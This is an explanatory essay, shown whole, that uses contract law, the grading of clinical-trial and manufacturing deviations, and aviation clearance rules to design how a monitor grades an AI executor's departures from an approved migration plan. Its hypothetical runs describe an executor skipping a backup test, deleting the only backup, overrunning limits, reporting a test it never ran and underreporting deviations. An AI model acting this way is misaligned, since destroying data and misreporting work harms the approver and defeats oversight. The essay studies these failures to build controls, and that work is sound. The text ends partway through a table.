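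Hallows (1960), in *Plante v. Jacobs*, reached the opposite result in Wisconsin. A builder had put the wall between the kitchen and the living room in the wrong place, making the living room more than a foot narrower. Moving the wall would have cost about $4,000 and damaged finished rooms, and experts for both sides testified that the error did not affect the price of the house. The court held that the builder had substantially performed the contract and gave the owners nothing for the wall, although they recovered the cost of smaller repairs, such as cracked plaster.

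These two decisions are hard to reconcile, since a family might well mind a cramped living room more than a streaky roof. Hallows relied partly on the fact that the house followed a stock floor plan without blueprints and the parties had not made every detail essential. The roofer, by contrast, admitted that he owed Mrs. Cope a roof of uniform colour. An approver who cares about an unusual detail should therefore write it into the plan, preferably with the reason.

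Both judges refused to define substantial performance as a percentage of the price or the work. Such a percentage would have the same weakness as a fitness score.

### Five factors applied to the missing backup test

The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law, lists five circumstances that bear on whether a failure is material. Open Casebook's *Breach* reprints the Restatement with its official comments. New Jersey Courts include the same five circumstances in a note to their model jury instructions.

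The table applies them to run 2, in which the executor skipped the backup test, at two different times.

| Factor | When the executor is about to switch | The next morning |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the expected benefit the injured party loses | The approver is about to lose the protection of a tested backup | The approver has a working application and all the records |
| Whether compensation would be adequate | No, if the records are lost | A test now would still give protection against faults that appear later |
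| How much the party at fault would forfeit | Very little, because the work so far remains usable | Rejecting the night's work would mean moving back to the old database |
| How likely a cure is | Very likely, because the executor can still run the test | Only partial, because the risk during the night has passed |
| Good faith and fair dealing | Unclear from the log | Depends partly on whether the executor reported the omission |

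Skipping the test is material just before the switch and probably immaterial by morning, when a builder in the executor's position would be entitled to payment. But the test was still required. Under the Restatement, even an immaterial failure can be a breach that entitles the injured party to damages.

Courts therefore decide separately whether someone broke the contract and what the other side may do about it. A plan's definition of deviation should also separate these questions. Run 2 deviates no matter when the monitor catches the omission. If the monitor catches it before the switch, it should block the switch. If it finds out in the morning, it should report the omission and have someone test the backup.

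### Wilfulness and cure

Cardozo would not excuse a builder who departed from the contract deliberately. The Restatement is less strict and makes good faith one of five factors in deciding whether a breach is material. In one of its examples, a builder completes a $250,000 supermarket except for a cover over a compressor, which he refuses to build because of an unrelated dispute. Another builder could add the cover for $300. The refusal is deliberate but not material, so the owner still has to pay the $40,000 balance, less damages.

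Even a material breach doesn't usually end a contract immediately. The injured party may suspend its own performance, which gives the other side time to correct, or "cure", the failure. In another of the Restatement's examples, an owner misses a $5,000 progress payment and the builder stops work. If the owner offers the money two days late, with compensation for the delay, the builder can't cancel. If a month passes without payment or explanation, it may be too late to cure. How long the builder has to wait depends on the same five factors, whether the delay makes it harder to arrange a substitute, and whether the contract makes prompt performance important.

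A monitor can follow the same sequence. It suspends the run by blocking the switch until the executor has tested the backup, and ends the run only if the executor can't or won't test it. The warnings in Elkoussy and Perez's experiment gave agents a similar chance to correct themselves. But cure is possible only while someone can still correct the failure, so it doesn't help once the executor has deleted the only backup.

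### Making a detail decisive in advance

The parties can avoid arguments about materiality by making a requirement an express condition. In the Restatement's example, a merchant charters a ship "on condition that" it reaches New York ready for loading by March 1. If it arrives on March 2, the merchant can refuse to load it without showing that the delay did any harm, because substantial performance doesn't satisfy an express condition.

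Judges want clear language before they reach such a harsh result. When it is unclear whether a term is a condition or only a promise, they generally treat it as a promise if the party who has to bring about the event controls it. Stock phrases don't always create a condition. If a printed form for a sale of land states that "time is of the essence", a seller who delivers the deed a day late can normally still enforce the sale. A court may excuse even a clear condition if enforcing it would cause a disproportionate loss, unless the condition was a material part of the bargain. The Restatement applies this rule to the Reading pipe and concludes that the builder might still recover the balance even if the owner had made payment expressly conditional on the right brand.

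For the migration, the author could write, "The executor may switch the application only on condition that the backup has passed its test." The monitor then doesn't have to judge whether a departure from that condition matters. The author should keep this language for the few steps that need it, because marking every step as critical doesn't help the monitor tell them apart.

A condition can also fail without anyone being at fault. In another of the Restatement's examples, a merchant agrees to pay for freight on condition that the ship sails directly to Portsmouth, and the ship stops at another port. The merchant owes nothing, but the shipowner hasn't broken the contract unless it also promised to sail directly. Run 5 is similar if the plan makes starting conditional on the list of tables being unchanged.

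### Stricter rules for goods

Buyers of ordinary goods don't have to accept substantial performance. Under the perfect tender rule in section 2-601 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a buyer can reject the goods if they fail "in any respect" to conform to the contract (New York State Senate, *Buyer's Rights on Improper Delivery*, 2014). The buyer can also accept all of them, or accept some commercial units and reject the rest.

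According to the comments to the Restatement, sellers get less sympathy than builders because a seller can usually take back rejected goods and resell them, while a builder can't take back a house on another person's land. The Code also softens the rule by giving sellers a right to cure, in some cases after the delivery date. Lawrence notes in *Cure After Breach of Contract Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts* that commentators hailed this right as one of the most innovative parts of the Code's law of sales. Once buyers have accepted the goods, they can return them only if the defect substantially impairs their value.

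The migration resembles a sale of goods until the switch, because the company can still discard the new tables and a strict standard does limited damage. After that it resembles a finished house, so the monitor should be strictest just before the switch.

The 1980 United Nations convention on international sales is more lenient than the perfect tender rule. A buyer can generally end the contract over a defect only if the breach is "fundamental". Article 25 defines this as a breach that substantially deprives the other party of what it was entitled to expect, unless neither the party in breach nor a reasonable person in its position would have foreseen that result. Foreseeability matters in deciding whether the executor was at fault, but a monitor should stop a serious harm even if nobody could have predicted it.

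### Certainty and fairness

English law divides contract terms into conditions, warranties and innominate terms. Any breach of a condition, however slight, lets the other side end the contract, while breach of a warranty leads only to damages. For an innominate term, whether the other side can end the contract depends on the consequences of the breach.

The leading case on innominate terms is the England and Wales Court of Appeal's *Hong Kong Fir Shipping Co Ltd v Kawasaki Kisen Kaisha Ltd* (1961). According to e-lawresources' *Hong Kong Fir Shipping v Kawasaki Kisen Kaisha*, the charterers had hired a ship for two years under a contract that required it to be seaworthy throughout. Engine trouble and an incompetent engine-room crew put the ship out of service for five weeks and then for another 15. The charterers ended the contract, and the court held them liable for doing so wrongfully.

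A ship can be unseaworthy because of a missing nail or a hole in the hull, so it made little sense to give every breach of the seaworthiness term the same effect. *Hong Kong Fir Shipping Co Ltd v Kawasaki Kisen Kaisha Ltd*, published by isurv, quotes a passage in which Lord Diplock says the court decides whether a breach releases the other party from further performance, unless the parties or Parliament have expressly settled the question. His test was whether the breach had deprived the charterers of substantially the whole benefit of the contract. Losing 20 weeks out of about 104 did not meet that test.

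The House of Lords preferred certainty in Bunge v. Tradax (1981). The buyers of a cargo of soya bean meal had to give at least 15 days' notice of when their ship would be ready to load, and their notice was a few days late. The sellers ended the contract, and the judges agreed that they could, whether or not the delay had caused serious harm. The sellers needed the notice to arrange their side of the loading, and traders in a chain of sales have to know immediately whether a contract still binds them.

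A standard that depends on the circumstances is fairer, but it is risky for anyone who has to act before a court has ruled. In *Walker & Co. v. Harrison* (Smith, 1957), a dry cleaner rented a neon sign for 36 months at $148.50 a month. Soon after it went up, someone threw a tomato at it, and it also had some rust and a few cobwebs. The cleaner telephoned repeatedly for the maintenance he was owed, then cancelled the contract. The court held that the delay in cleaning the sign was irritating but not material. The cleaner had committed the material breach himself by refusing to pay, and the sign company recovered the remaining $5,197.50.

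Like the cleaner, a monitor has to decide at once, and a wrong halt can do more damage than the departure that prompted it. It therefore needs more certainty than a judge does. The plan's author can provide this by treating the backup test as a condition in the English-law sense, so that any departure from it stops the run. A detail such as the format of the morning report can be treated as a warranty, so that the monitor records a departure without stopping the run. For everything in between, the monitor should suspend the action if waiting is safe and ask the approver.

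### What a monitor can assess in time

Courts usually judge a breach after it has happened, with evidence from both sides and the power to award money. The court could leave Kent with the wrong pipe because it could compensate him for any loss in value. An executor has no money to pay damages. Its supplier may owe compensation under a separate contract, but that won't recover lost records or make leaked ones private again.

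The Restatement's concern about forfeiture also applies differently here. A builder who loses the final payment has already put in months of labour and materials, while an executor loses nothing when its work goes to waste. The approver, who is also the injured party, suffers the loss from a halt. Courts are more lenient towards failures that come late, after the builder has done most of the work. Copying this leniency would be dangerous in the migration, where the actions that are hardest to undo come last. In run 3, the executor had finished seven of the eight steps when it deleted the only backup.

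The likelihood of a cure is probably the easiest factor for a monitor to assess, because it can check whether the missing step is still possible and ask the executor to do it. The monitor can replace the question of whether compensation would be adequate with whether the action can be undone, using a list of irreversible actions prepared by the author. It can also estimate what would be lost by halting if the plan describes a safe stopping state for each stage.

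The loss of expected benefit is harder to assess. A monitor can do so only if the plan's author has recorded the purpose of each important step, because it can't hold a hearing during the run to find out what the approver wanted. Good faith is the least useful factor during the run because innocent motives don't make a deletion any easier to reverse, though an executor's report of a test it never ran is a good reason to halt.

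## Grading deviations in clinical trials and drug manufacturing

The people who run clinical trials record every deviation but spend most of their effort on the few that could harm a patient or make the results unreliable. Trials produce too many deviations to spend months deciding whether each one mattered, as a court can with a departure from a contract.

A trial's protocol is an approved plan. The sponsor, usually a drug company, writes it, and an ethics committee approves it before anyone enrols a patient. Doctors called investigators then carry it out, often at dozens of hospitals, while the sponsor's monitors compare their records with the protocol.

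### Important deviations and serious breaches

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes shared standards for drug regulators, defines a protocol deviation as any departure, however small, from the protocol's design or procedures. An important protocol deviation is one that might significantly affect the completeness, accuracy or reliability of the data, or a participant's rights, safety or well-being.

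The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026) contains the current ICH rules for running trials. Investigators should document every deviation and, for important ones, explain what happened and try to prevent a repeat. The sponsor sets the criteria for importance for each trial, since a late blood test may be trivial in one and ruin another. Investigators should deviate on purpose only to remove an immediate hazard to participants.

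The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adopts the ICH definitions in *Protocol Deviations for Clinical Investigations of Drugs, Biological Products, and Devices* (2024), which it still listed as a draft in August 2026. Its examples of important deviations include giving the wrong dose, failing to collect data on the trial's main outcome, and failing to obtain a participant's consent. A signed consent form missing the participant's initials on one page belongs in the lower grade.

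EU law adds a separate category, the serious breach. This is a breach of the protocol or of the EU's clinical trials regulation that is likely to affect, to a significant degree, participants' safety and rights or the reliability of the data. The sponsor must notify the authorities within seven days of becoming aware of it. The definition sounds almost the same as the one for an important deviation, but EMA's *Guideline for the notification of serious breaches of Regulation (EU) No 536/2014* (2023) warns that a case can be either one without being the other. It works through examples like these:

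| Case | Serious breach? |
|---|---|
| A participant takes a drug two days past its expiry date, once. The drug was stable and did no harm. | No |
| A participant repeatedly receives the wrong dose. | Yes, even if no harm follows |
| An investigator fails to report one serious adverse event. | No, unless this endangers others or keeps happening |
| A hospital works from an old version of the protocol and enrols six of ten patients without a required brain scan. | Yes |
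| A participant comes to harm because the protocol's own dosing instructions were wrong. | Yes |
| One hospital sends questionnaires to other hospitals' patients, to save them the work, without the patients' consent. | Yes, because of the patients' privacy |

These grades depend on risk and people's rights, and very little on blame. The hospital with the questionnaires meant well, and whoever followed the faulty dosing instructions did what the plan required. A lucky outcome doesn't lower the grade either, and it shouldn't for run 2 of the migration.

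### How common deviations are

Ken Getz's group at the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development has collected most of the available numbers. One of its studies, described in *Quantifying protocol deviation experience by clinical phase* (Applied Clinical Trials), covered 187 protocols that received final approval between 2013 and 2018 and finished before the end of 2019. A quarter were for phase I trials (small early tests), 39% for phase II and 36% for phase III. The phase I protocols had the fewest deviations, and the proportion of patients involved in those deviations was about half that in later phases.

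Pivotal trials, the large ones that regulators rely on when deciding whether to approve a drug, had a mean of 104 deviations each in 2015 and 119 in 2020, according to Getz's slides in CTTI's *The State of Clinical Trials* (2025). Clinical Leader's *Endpoints, Procedures, And Deviations Are On The Rise* (2026), an interview with Getz, cites a Tufts finding that the mean has since more than doubled. The trials have also grown, according to CTTI, from an average of 187 procedures per phase III pivotal protocol in 2015 to 301 in 2025.

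The early figures look suspiciously low. The average phase III pivotal trial in 2015 had 597 patients, so 104 deviations would be about one for every six patients, in trials with well over a hundred procedures. Getz told Clinical Leader that companies have historically not captured these data well, so some of the increase may come from better record-keeping. A company that starts properly logging its AI executor's departures from the plan should likewise expect the recorded number to rise, even if the executor performs no worse than before.

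Many deviations are mundane. *Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Cancer Clinical Trials* reports 4,805 deviations among 2,745 patients between January 2020 and June 2022. About 45% were phone or video visits, and another 45% were late or missed procedures. Replacing hospital visits with phone calls probably protected many of those patients, but it still deviated from what the ethics committee had approved.

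Sponsors can also formally amend the protocol. CTTI reports that 82% of phase III protocols in a sample from 2018–2021 had at least one substantial amendment, up from 66% in 2013–2015. Pharmaceutical Outsourcing's *Doubling Down on Protocol Amendments and Deviations* cites a Tufts estimate that carrying out amendments to phase II and III trials costs $7–8 billion a year. FDA would prefer sponsors to write looser protocols from the start, with wider visit windows and fewer nonessential activities.

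### Deviations in a drug factory

Drug manufacturers work from written instructions for each batch. Suppose the instructions say to dry the granules for a batch of tablets for 30 minutes at 55–65°C, and the dryer reaches 68°C. Under part 211 of title 21 of the US Code of Federal Regulations and the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice, the company would typically do the following:

1. **Record.** The operator notes the temperature at the time. Part 211 requires companies to record and justify any deviation from the written procedures.
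2. **Contain.** Staff set the batch aside, along with any others that may have gone through the dryer while it was running hot.
3. **Classify.** The quality department grades the deviation as minor, major or critical, depending on how likely it is to affect the product and the patient.
4. **Investigate.** Part 211 requires a thorough investigation of any unexplained discrepancy. The investigation has to extend to other batches that may have the same problem, even if the company has already shipped them.
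5. **Correct.** The company repairs the thermostat and might add an alarm so that the fault doesn't recur.
6. **Decide on the batch.** The quality department releases or rejects it. In the EU, a named expert called the Qualified Person has to certify each batch before sale.

Drug manufacturers quarantine an affected batch before grading the deviation so that it can't hurt anyone while people debate the grade. An AI monitor can likewise block a doubtful deletion before grading it.

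To decide on the batch, the company needs the record of how it made the tablets as well as a good laboratory result. Many tests destroy the tablets, so the laboratory checks only a sample, and the company relies on the record for the rest. Someone has to make an equivalent decision the morning after a migration, when they choose whether to keep the new database or go back to the old one.

### Ranges in which nobody needs to ask

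The hot batch may well be fine. Suppose earlier experiments showed that granules dried for 30 minutes come out well at 50 to 70°C. ICH's guideline Q8 defines this as a proven acceptable range, meaning a range for one parameter that gives acceptable quality while the others stay constant. The operator still records 68°C because it was outside the instructions, but the justification takes only a few lines.

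A separate range for each parameter can mislead, though. Suppose that at 60°C any drying time from 20 to 40 minutes also works. It doesn't follow that 70°C for 40 minutes works, because the two together might degrade the drug. Q8 therefore also describes a design space, a set of combinations of materials and process settings that the company has shown to give good quality. For the dryer, it might be:

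80 ≤ temperature in °C + time in minutes ≤ 100

with the temperature between 50 and 70 and the time between 20 and 40. This allows 68°C for 30 minutes but excludes 70°C for 40 minutes, and also 50°C for 20 minutes, which would leave the granules damp.

The company proposes the design space and the regulator approves it. After that, moving within it doesn't count as a change, but moving outside it does and would normally need the regulator's approval.

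The same idea works for settings that an AI executor has to adjust during the work. Suppose rehearsals show that the old database can handle 32 copying connections with 500 records each at a time, or eight connections with 2,000 records each. Setting separate limits of 32 connections and 2,000 records per connection would permit both at once, which is four times the tested load. A better limit is connections × records per connection ≤ 16,000, provided the rehearsals cover a few combinations in between. Most envelopes are based on the author's judgement of what is dangerous. A design space also requires evidence that the permitted combinations work, which takes longer but gives the executor more freedom.

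### The dispute over planned deviations

Sometimes a manufacturer knows in advance that it won't follow the instructions. For example, its usual dryer may be away for repair, so it wants to use an older one for the next three batches. Some companies call this a planned deviation and have the quality department approve it in writing beforehand.

Critics reply that a planned departure is a change and should go through the company's change procedure, which requires people to assess the effects before approving it. Supporters find that procedure too slow for an arrangement that will last a week. The EU guide is closer to the critics' view. It tells manufacturers to avoid deviations as far as possible, and its annex on batch certification discusses certifying a batch after an *unexpected* deviation, which a planned one is not.

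Clinical trial regulators have a similar disagreement. FDA allows an investigator to occasionally plan a departure from the protocol for a single participant, such as enrolling someone above the maximum age, if the sponsor and the ethics committee agree first. EMA's text of the ICH guideline has no such exception.

The critics seem to be right about AI plans. If the approver agrees that the executor may skip creating the table tonight, the simplest course is to amend the plan, with an expiry time, and give the monitor the new version. Otherwise the monitor will report a deviation the approver has already accepted.

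### Changes that FDA approves in advance

The closest existing equivalent to an approved AI plan is probably FDA's predetermined change control plan for medical devices that contain AI, such as software that looks for tumours on scans. A manufacturer must ordinarily make a new submission to FDA for any change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, which is awkward for software that improves with retraining. In December 2022, Congress allowed FDA to approve a plan for future changes along with the device.

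FDA's guidance on these plans, which it made final for AI-enabled devices in December 2024, asks for three parts:

- a description of the specific modifications the manufacturer intends to make
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, including the data to use and the results that count as a pass
- an assessment of their benefits and risks.

Suppose the plan for the tumour software covers retraining it on images from new makes of scanner. The manufacturer can release the retrained version without a new submission if it passes the tests in the protocol, and otherwise keeps the old version in use. If FDA cleared the software only for adults, the plan does not cover changing it for use on children, so the ordinary rules apply to that change. Selling the modified device without a submission that those rules require is illegal.

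So the plan authorises a kind of change, together with the method and the test, before anyone has made the change. A list of approved steps can't do this, and an envelope doesn't usually specify a test. The migration plan could include a clause of the same kind:

> If the copy tool fails, the executor may use its own script, provided the script writes only to the new database and has first copied 1,000 sample records with matching checksums.

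Under this clause, the replacement script in run 4 is authorised only if it passes the test. To move the records to a different brand of database instead, the executor must go back to the approver. Run 4 still exceeds its time and cost limits, which the clause doesn't change.

The comparison has limits. A device manufacturer has months to write its plan, and FDA reviewers examine it closely. The approver of a migration may have ten minutes, so the plan can realistically include one or two such clauses, but not twenty.

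### Where grading goes wrong

People grade deviations inconsistently. *Using Large Language Models for Advanced and Flexible Labelling of Protocol Deviations* reports that at the drug company Roche, the subcategories of deviations varied widely between studies despite attempts to standardise them. Site staff also differed in language, training and documentation habits. This evidence is about types of deviation, not grades, but grading requires more judgement, so it is unlikely to be more consistent. In manufacturing, part 211 doesn't define minor, major and critical, so companies write their own definitions. The hot dryer could be a minor deviation at one factory and a major one at another.

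FDA's main remedy is for the protocol to specify in advance which types of deviation are important. It also wants sponsors to avoid counting problems that aren't departures from the protocol. For example, a missing signature on a hospital's list of delegated tasks needs fixing, but it isn't a protocol deviation if the protocol doesn't mention that signature. Galuchie, Stewart and Meloni (2021), in *Protocol Deviations*, also want a clearer definition, to reduce noise and reveal important cases quickly.

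A second weakness is that the person choosing the grade often benefits from a low one. A critical deviation can hold up a valuable batch. In a European trial, the sponsor decides whether a breach is serious, and a serious breach becomes public after the authorities have assessed it and may lead to an inspection. EMA partly addresses this conflict of interest by requiring records. If a contractor that assesses breaches for the sponsor thinks one is serious and the sponsor disagrees, someone must record both positions and the sponsor's reasons for not reporting it. Part 211 gives the decision to a quality unit with the authority to reject batches.

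An AI executor shouldn't grade its own deviations, for the same reason. An approver who wants the new database by morning also shouldn't be able to lower a grade without a record. The log should keep the original grade, any later grade and the reason for the change, and someone should occasionally reread a sample of the deviations graded minor.

The last problem is repetition. A forgotten entry in the migration's morning report hardly matters, but the same omission on six nights out of ten suggests that the executor is ignoring part of the plan. A monitor that grades each event separately will miss this pattern. FDA asks sponsors to review the types and numbers of lesser deviations and to reclassify them if necessary. If similar deviations recur, the sponsor or investigator should look for the root cause. EMA's ICH text also sets limits for the trial as a whole, and exceeding them prompts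 a search for a systemic problem. A sponsor should consider dropping an investigator whose significant failures persist despite attempts to correct them.

### Grades for an AI executor

The seven days that European sponsors have for a serious breach are far too long for a monitor watching a database migration. The plan's author therefore has to do most of the grading beforehand, by kind of action. For the migration, the result might look like this:

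| Grade | Test | Example | During the run | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | The plan allows it | Run 1 creates the tables early | Log it | Nothing |
| Minor | It can't plausibly harm the records, the company or anyone else | The morning report omits a leftover file | Log it and remind the executor | Count it by type, and regrade it as major if it keeps happening |
| Major | It removes a safeguard or crosses a limit, but someone can still put it right | Run 2 reaches the switch with an untested backup, or run 4 passes $400 | Block the next step until the executor corrects the problem or the approver decides, and make a safe stop if neither happens in time | Find the cause |
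| Critical | It does permanent harm, infringes someone's rights or conceals what happened | Run 3 deletes the only backup, or the executor reports a test it never ran | Revoke the executor's credentials and bring the system to a safe state | Check the executor's other runs, and don't let it resume without the approver's consent |

If the monitor blocks the deletion in run 3, the first attempt is only major, but a second attempt by another route is critical. Run 2 stays major even if nobody notices the missing test until morning. Run 5 gets no grade because the separate rule on plan invalidation halts it.

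When the monitor can't tell which of two grades applies, it should act on the higher one if the next action is irreversible and on the lower one otherwise. Someone can correct the grade later. The EMA similarly tells sponsors with good evidence of a serious breach to report it without waiting to finish investigating.

Some agent systems already grade their responses. Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *MI9*, describe one with four levels of containment:

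1. The agent carries on under closer monitoring, with a person checking high-risk decisions.
2. The agent may finish its current task but can't make new plans or change its goals until someone has reviewed it.
3. The agent loses some of its tools, or keeps only read-only versions of them.
4. The system moves the agent to an isolated environment where its tools return simulated results.

In an example for an investment bank, a trading agent gets extra monitoring if it strays more than two standard deviations from its strategy, loses tools if it touches an instrument it isn't authorised to trade, and goes into isolation if its position exceeds 150% of the limit. These responses are meant to avoid abrupt stops, since shutting an agent off halfway through a transaction may leave the bank exposed to losses.

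Wang and colleagues report that MI9 detected 99.8% of violations across 1,033 scenarios but stopped only about 58% of attempted violations before they were complete. Both figures are weak evidence of how MI9 would perform with real agents, because language models wrote the scenarios, produced the logs and scored the results.

Applying the fourth level during the migration could also leave the real database frozen. If the monitor isolated the executor halfway through the copying, the executor might issue the command to lift the freeze and receive only a simulated confirmation. The monitor, or another program outside the isolated environment, would have to carry out the safe stop itself.

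## Air traffic clearances and the authority to depart from them

A pilot's approved plan can become dangerous within seconds, leaving no time to ask for a new one. Aviation rules therefore state in advance when pilots may depart from the plan, how far, and whom they must tell.

In aviation, the approved plan is an air traffic clearance, and the approver is an air traffic controller. Before a flight, the airline or its crew files a flight plan, which is only a request. The controller may clear the aircraft for a different route or altitude because of other traffic. The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes a clearance in *Section 4. ATC Clearances and Aircraft Separation* as permission to proceed under specified conditions, given to prevent collisions between known aircraft. A clearance doesn't permit the pilot to break any other rule. If following it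 would be unsafe, the pilot has to ask for a different one.

### What a clearance fixes

According to the European rules on EUR-Lex, a clearance includes the aircraft's identity, how far it may go before it needs another clearance, and its altitudes. It also includes the route when necessary, and other instructions such as an expiry time.

Pilots decide much of the rest. If a controller clears a descent "at pilot's discretion", the pilot may start it at any time, descend at any rate and level off on the way down. But the pilot can't return to an altitude after leaving it, presumably because the controller may have given it to another aircraft. A migration plan could similarly let the executor choose when to switch the application after the checks have passed, but require permission to switch back, because customers would by then be changing records in the new database.

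The latest clearance takes precedence over earlier ones. Under the FAA rule, if a controller changes or restates the altitude to maintain without repeating earlier altitude restrictions, those restrictions lapse. That works for trained people who use standard phrases, but it would be a bad default for an AI plan, because an approver who types "fine, use your own script" probably doesn't mean to cancel the $400 limit. The plan should include a rule that limits stay in force after an amendment unless the approver removes them.

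European crews must read back the safety-related parts of a spoken clearance, including the route, runway, altitude, heading and speed, to confirm that both sides have the same plan. The controller must listen and correct any mistake. This catches a misheard number, but two people can say the same words and understand them differently. If an executor read back "clean up leftover files", the approver would not learn which files it intends to delete, so a list of those files would be a much better readback.

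### Numerical tolerances

No aircraft holds an exact speed, so the rules give margins.

| Quantity | Margin | What the pilot does outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed that a controller has assigned | 10 knots or Mach 0.02 either way | Corrects the speed |
| Average cruising speed in the flight plan | 5% either way | Informs the controller |
| Rate of climb or descent | At least 500 feet a minute | Informs the controller |
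| Track over the ground | No figure | Turns back towards the track at once |

The first and third rows come from the FAA manual, and the others from the UK CAA's *SERA.8020 Adherence to flight plan*, the British version of a European rule. British pilots must also report a large enough error in their estimated time at the next reporting point. The British figures may not apply in the EU, because the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/404* (2024) has since updated the EU rules on departures from the flight plan to follow newer standards from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency.

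At 470 knots, 5% is about 23 knots, more than twice the margin for an assigned speed. The stricter margin makes sense because controllers assign speeds to space aircraft. The FAA chapter gives no margin for holding an assigned altitude, and the aircraft above may be only 1,000 feet away.

### Three grounds for departing

Under the US rule, eCFR's *§ 91.123 Compliance with ATC clearances and instructions*, a pilot may not deviate from a clearance without an amended one, except in an emergency or in response to a resolution advisory. A pilot who is unsure what a clearance means must ask immediately.

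A resolution advisory is an instruction to climb or descend, issued by the aircraft's traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), which tracks other aircraft through their radio transponders. The traffic advisory that comes first only tells the crew to look for the other aircraft, and doesn't justify departing from a clearance. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Bulletin 22* describes crews who ignored a controller's instructions after a traffic advisory, or after just seeing another aircraft on the display. *ACAS Bulletin 19* warns that manoeuvring on that basis can bring aircraft too close together.

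A pilot who deviates from a clearance in an emergency or because of a resolution advisory must tell the controller as soon as possible. In an emergency requiring immediate action, eCFR's *§ 91.3 Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* lets the pilot break any of the general flight rules, but only "to the extent required to meet that emergency". The FAA can then demand a written report. It can also request a report, due within 48 hours, from a pilot who broke no rule but received priority over other traffic in an emergency.

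An amended clearance is different because the approver has changed the plan. Such changes are common. CANSO's *Why flight plan adherence matters* cites an estimate that in June and July 2025 an average of 1,918 flights a day changed altitude into regulated airspace for reasons other than weather. Controllers often agree to such requests because they want to be helpful and to avoid a long discussion, though the effects can reach well beyond the aircraft that asked. An approver who accepts every amendment an executor proposes may cause similar trouble for other teams.

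### Pilot deviations and what gets reported

The FAA uses "pilot deviation" more narrowly than the words suggest. Flying quotes the definition as an action by a pilot that results in a violation of a federal aviation regulation or of the rules for an air defence zone. A pilot who correctly follows a resolution advisory has deviated from the clearance but hasn't committed a pilot deviation, because the regulation allows it.

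The consequences of a deviation range from a conversation to action against the pilot's licence. In cases involving foreign airlines, for example, the FAA's *N 8900.577* lets the investigator counsel the pilot and close the file. According to AVweb, pilots can't use the FAA's Compliance Program, the alternative to formal enforcement, if they acted intentionally, recklessly or fraudulently, or if they won't cooperate. The FAA removes a pilot's identity from the record within 90 days after the pilot completes the program and two years after an administrative action, but never for a formal violation. It generally waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the pilot reports it to NASA's confidential reporting system within ten days.

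This leniency should make pilots more willing to admit mistakes, but the number of reports then depends partly on how safe pilots feel making them. Removing names probably also makes repeat offenders harder to spot. A company has no reason to remove an AI executor's name from its log, but it does have to watch the executor's incentives. If developers train the executor to produce runs with few reported deviations, it may learn to underreport them.

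### Two instructions over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner bound for Barcelona and a Boeing cargo aircraft bound for Brussels were flying on crossing paths at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's air accident investigation agency, the BFU, reconstructs the last minute before they collided.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
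|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS gives both crews a traffic advisory |
| 43 | The controller in Zurich tells the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend, and both crews start descending |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev |
| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report a "TCAS descent", which the controller doesn't hear |
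| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board |

The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that the TCAS resolution advisory was to climb. The captain answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller had noticed the conflict at least a minute too late to keep the required distance between the aircraft. He was covering two workstations while a colleague rested, and a telephone fault had delayed him as he dealt with a third aircraft. He didn't know about the resolution advisories.

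The two TCAS units coordinate their advice, so if both crews had followed it, one aircraft would have climbed and the other descended. The crews would probably also have avoided a collision if both had followed the controller. He had given the Boeing no instruction, and if it had stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. The aircraft collided because one crew obeyed the controller and the other obeyed TCAS.

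The Tupolev crew's documents didn't make clear whether to obey the controller or TCAS. One passage in the aircraft's manual prohibited manoeuvres against a resolution advisory, while another described looking out and following the controller as the most important ways to avoid a collision. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control. ICAO's procedures described TCAS as an aid to pilots, who kept full authority to choose how to resolve a conflict. European regulators, however, had issued guidance in 1998 that pilots should follow TCAS if it disagreed with the controller. The BFU concluded that the rules were incomplete and partly contradictory, and listed this among the causes, along with the staffing in Zurich.

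In October 2002, before their final report, the investigators recommended that ICAO set a clear order of precedence. Under the revised wording in ICAO's *Procedures for Air Navigation Services*, pilots are to follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and never to manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory. Stall, wind shear and ground proximity warnings take precedence over TCAS. European law now also requires pilots to follow TCAS over the controller. The American regulation only permits them to depart from their clearance, although the FAA's manual instructs them to respond to the advisory immediately.

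There are good reasons to rank TCAS above the controller. According to safety advice that FlightGlobal reported after the collision, the controller's radar updates more slowly than TCAS and is less accurate, especially when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. The controller also may not know what instruction the other crew has received from TCAS.

Pilots have not always followed the rule, even though it is clear. Learmount describes a later case in which a Boeing 767 pilot climbed on a controller's instruction despite a resolution advisory to descend, while an Airbus was climbing as its own TCAS had instructed. The aircraft missed each other by 400 feet vertically and half a kilometre horizontally. Some wording still leaves room for doubt. In *SIB 2013-11R1* (2013), the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA) warned that crews might read their manuals as permission to disregard an advisory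 because of what they can see. The FAA's manual does allow this if the crew have definitely seen the aircraft concerned and can stay clear of it, while ICAO cautions that they may be looking at the wrong one.

An AI executor can also receive conflicting orders. The monitor might halt the migration just as the approver sends a message saying "carry on". Or the executor might have begun a safe stop and be about to lift the freeze when a second monitoring program revokes its credentials. The plan should rank a halt above an instruction to continue, and should allow only the approver to interrupt a safe stop. Similarly, once a pilot reports a resolution advisory, European controllers may not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports being clear of the conflict. Every person and program that can give the executor orders needs to use the same ranking.

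### Writing a permitted departure

Suppose the disk that holds the migration's backup starts to fail at 2 a.m. The envelope allows customer records to go only to the new database and the backup server, and the approver is asleep. A clause modelled on the rules for resolution advisories could let the executor save the backup:

| Part of the clause | In the air | In the migration |
|---|---|---|
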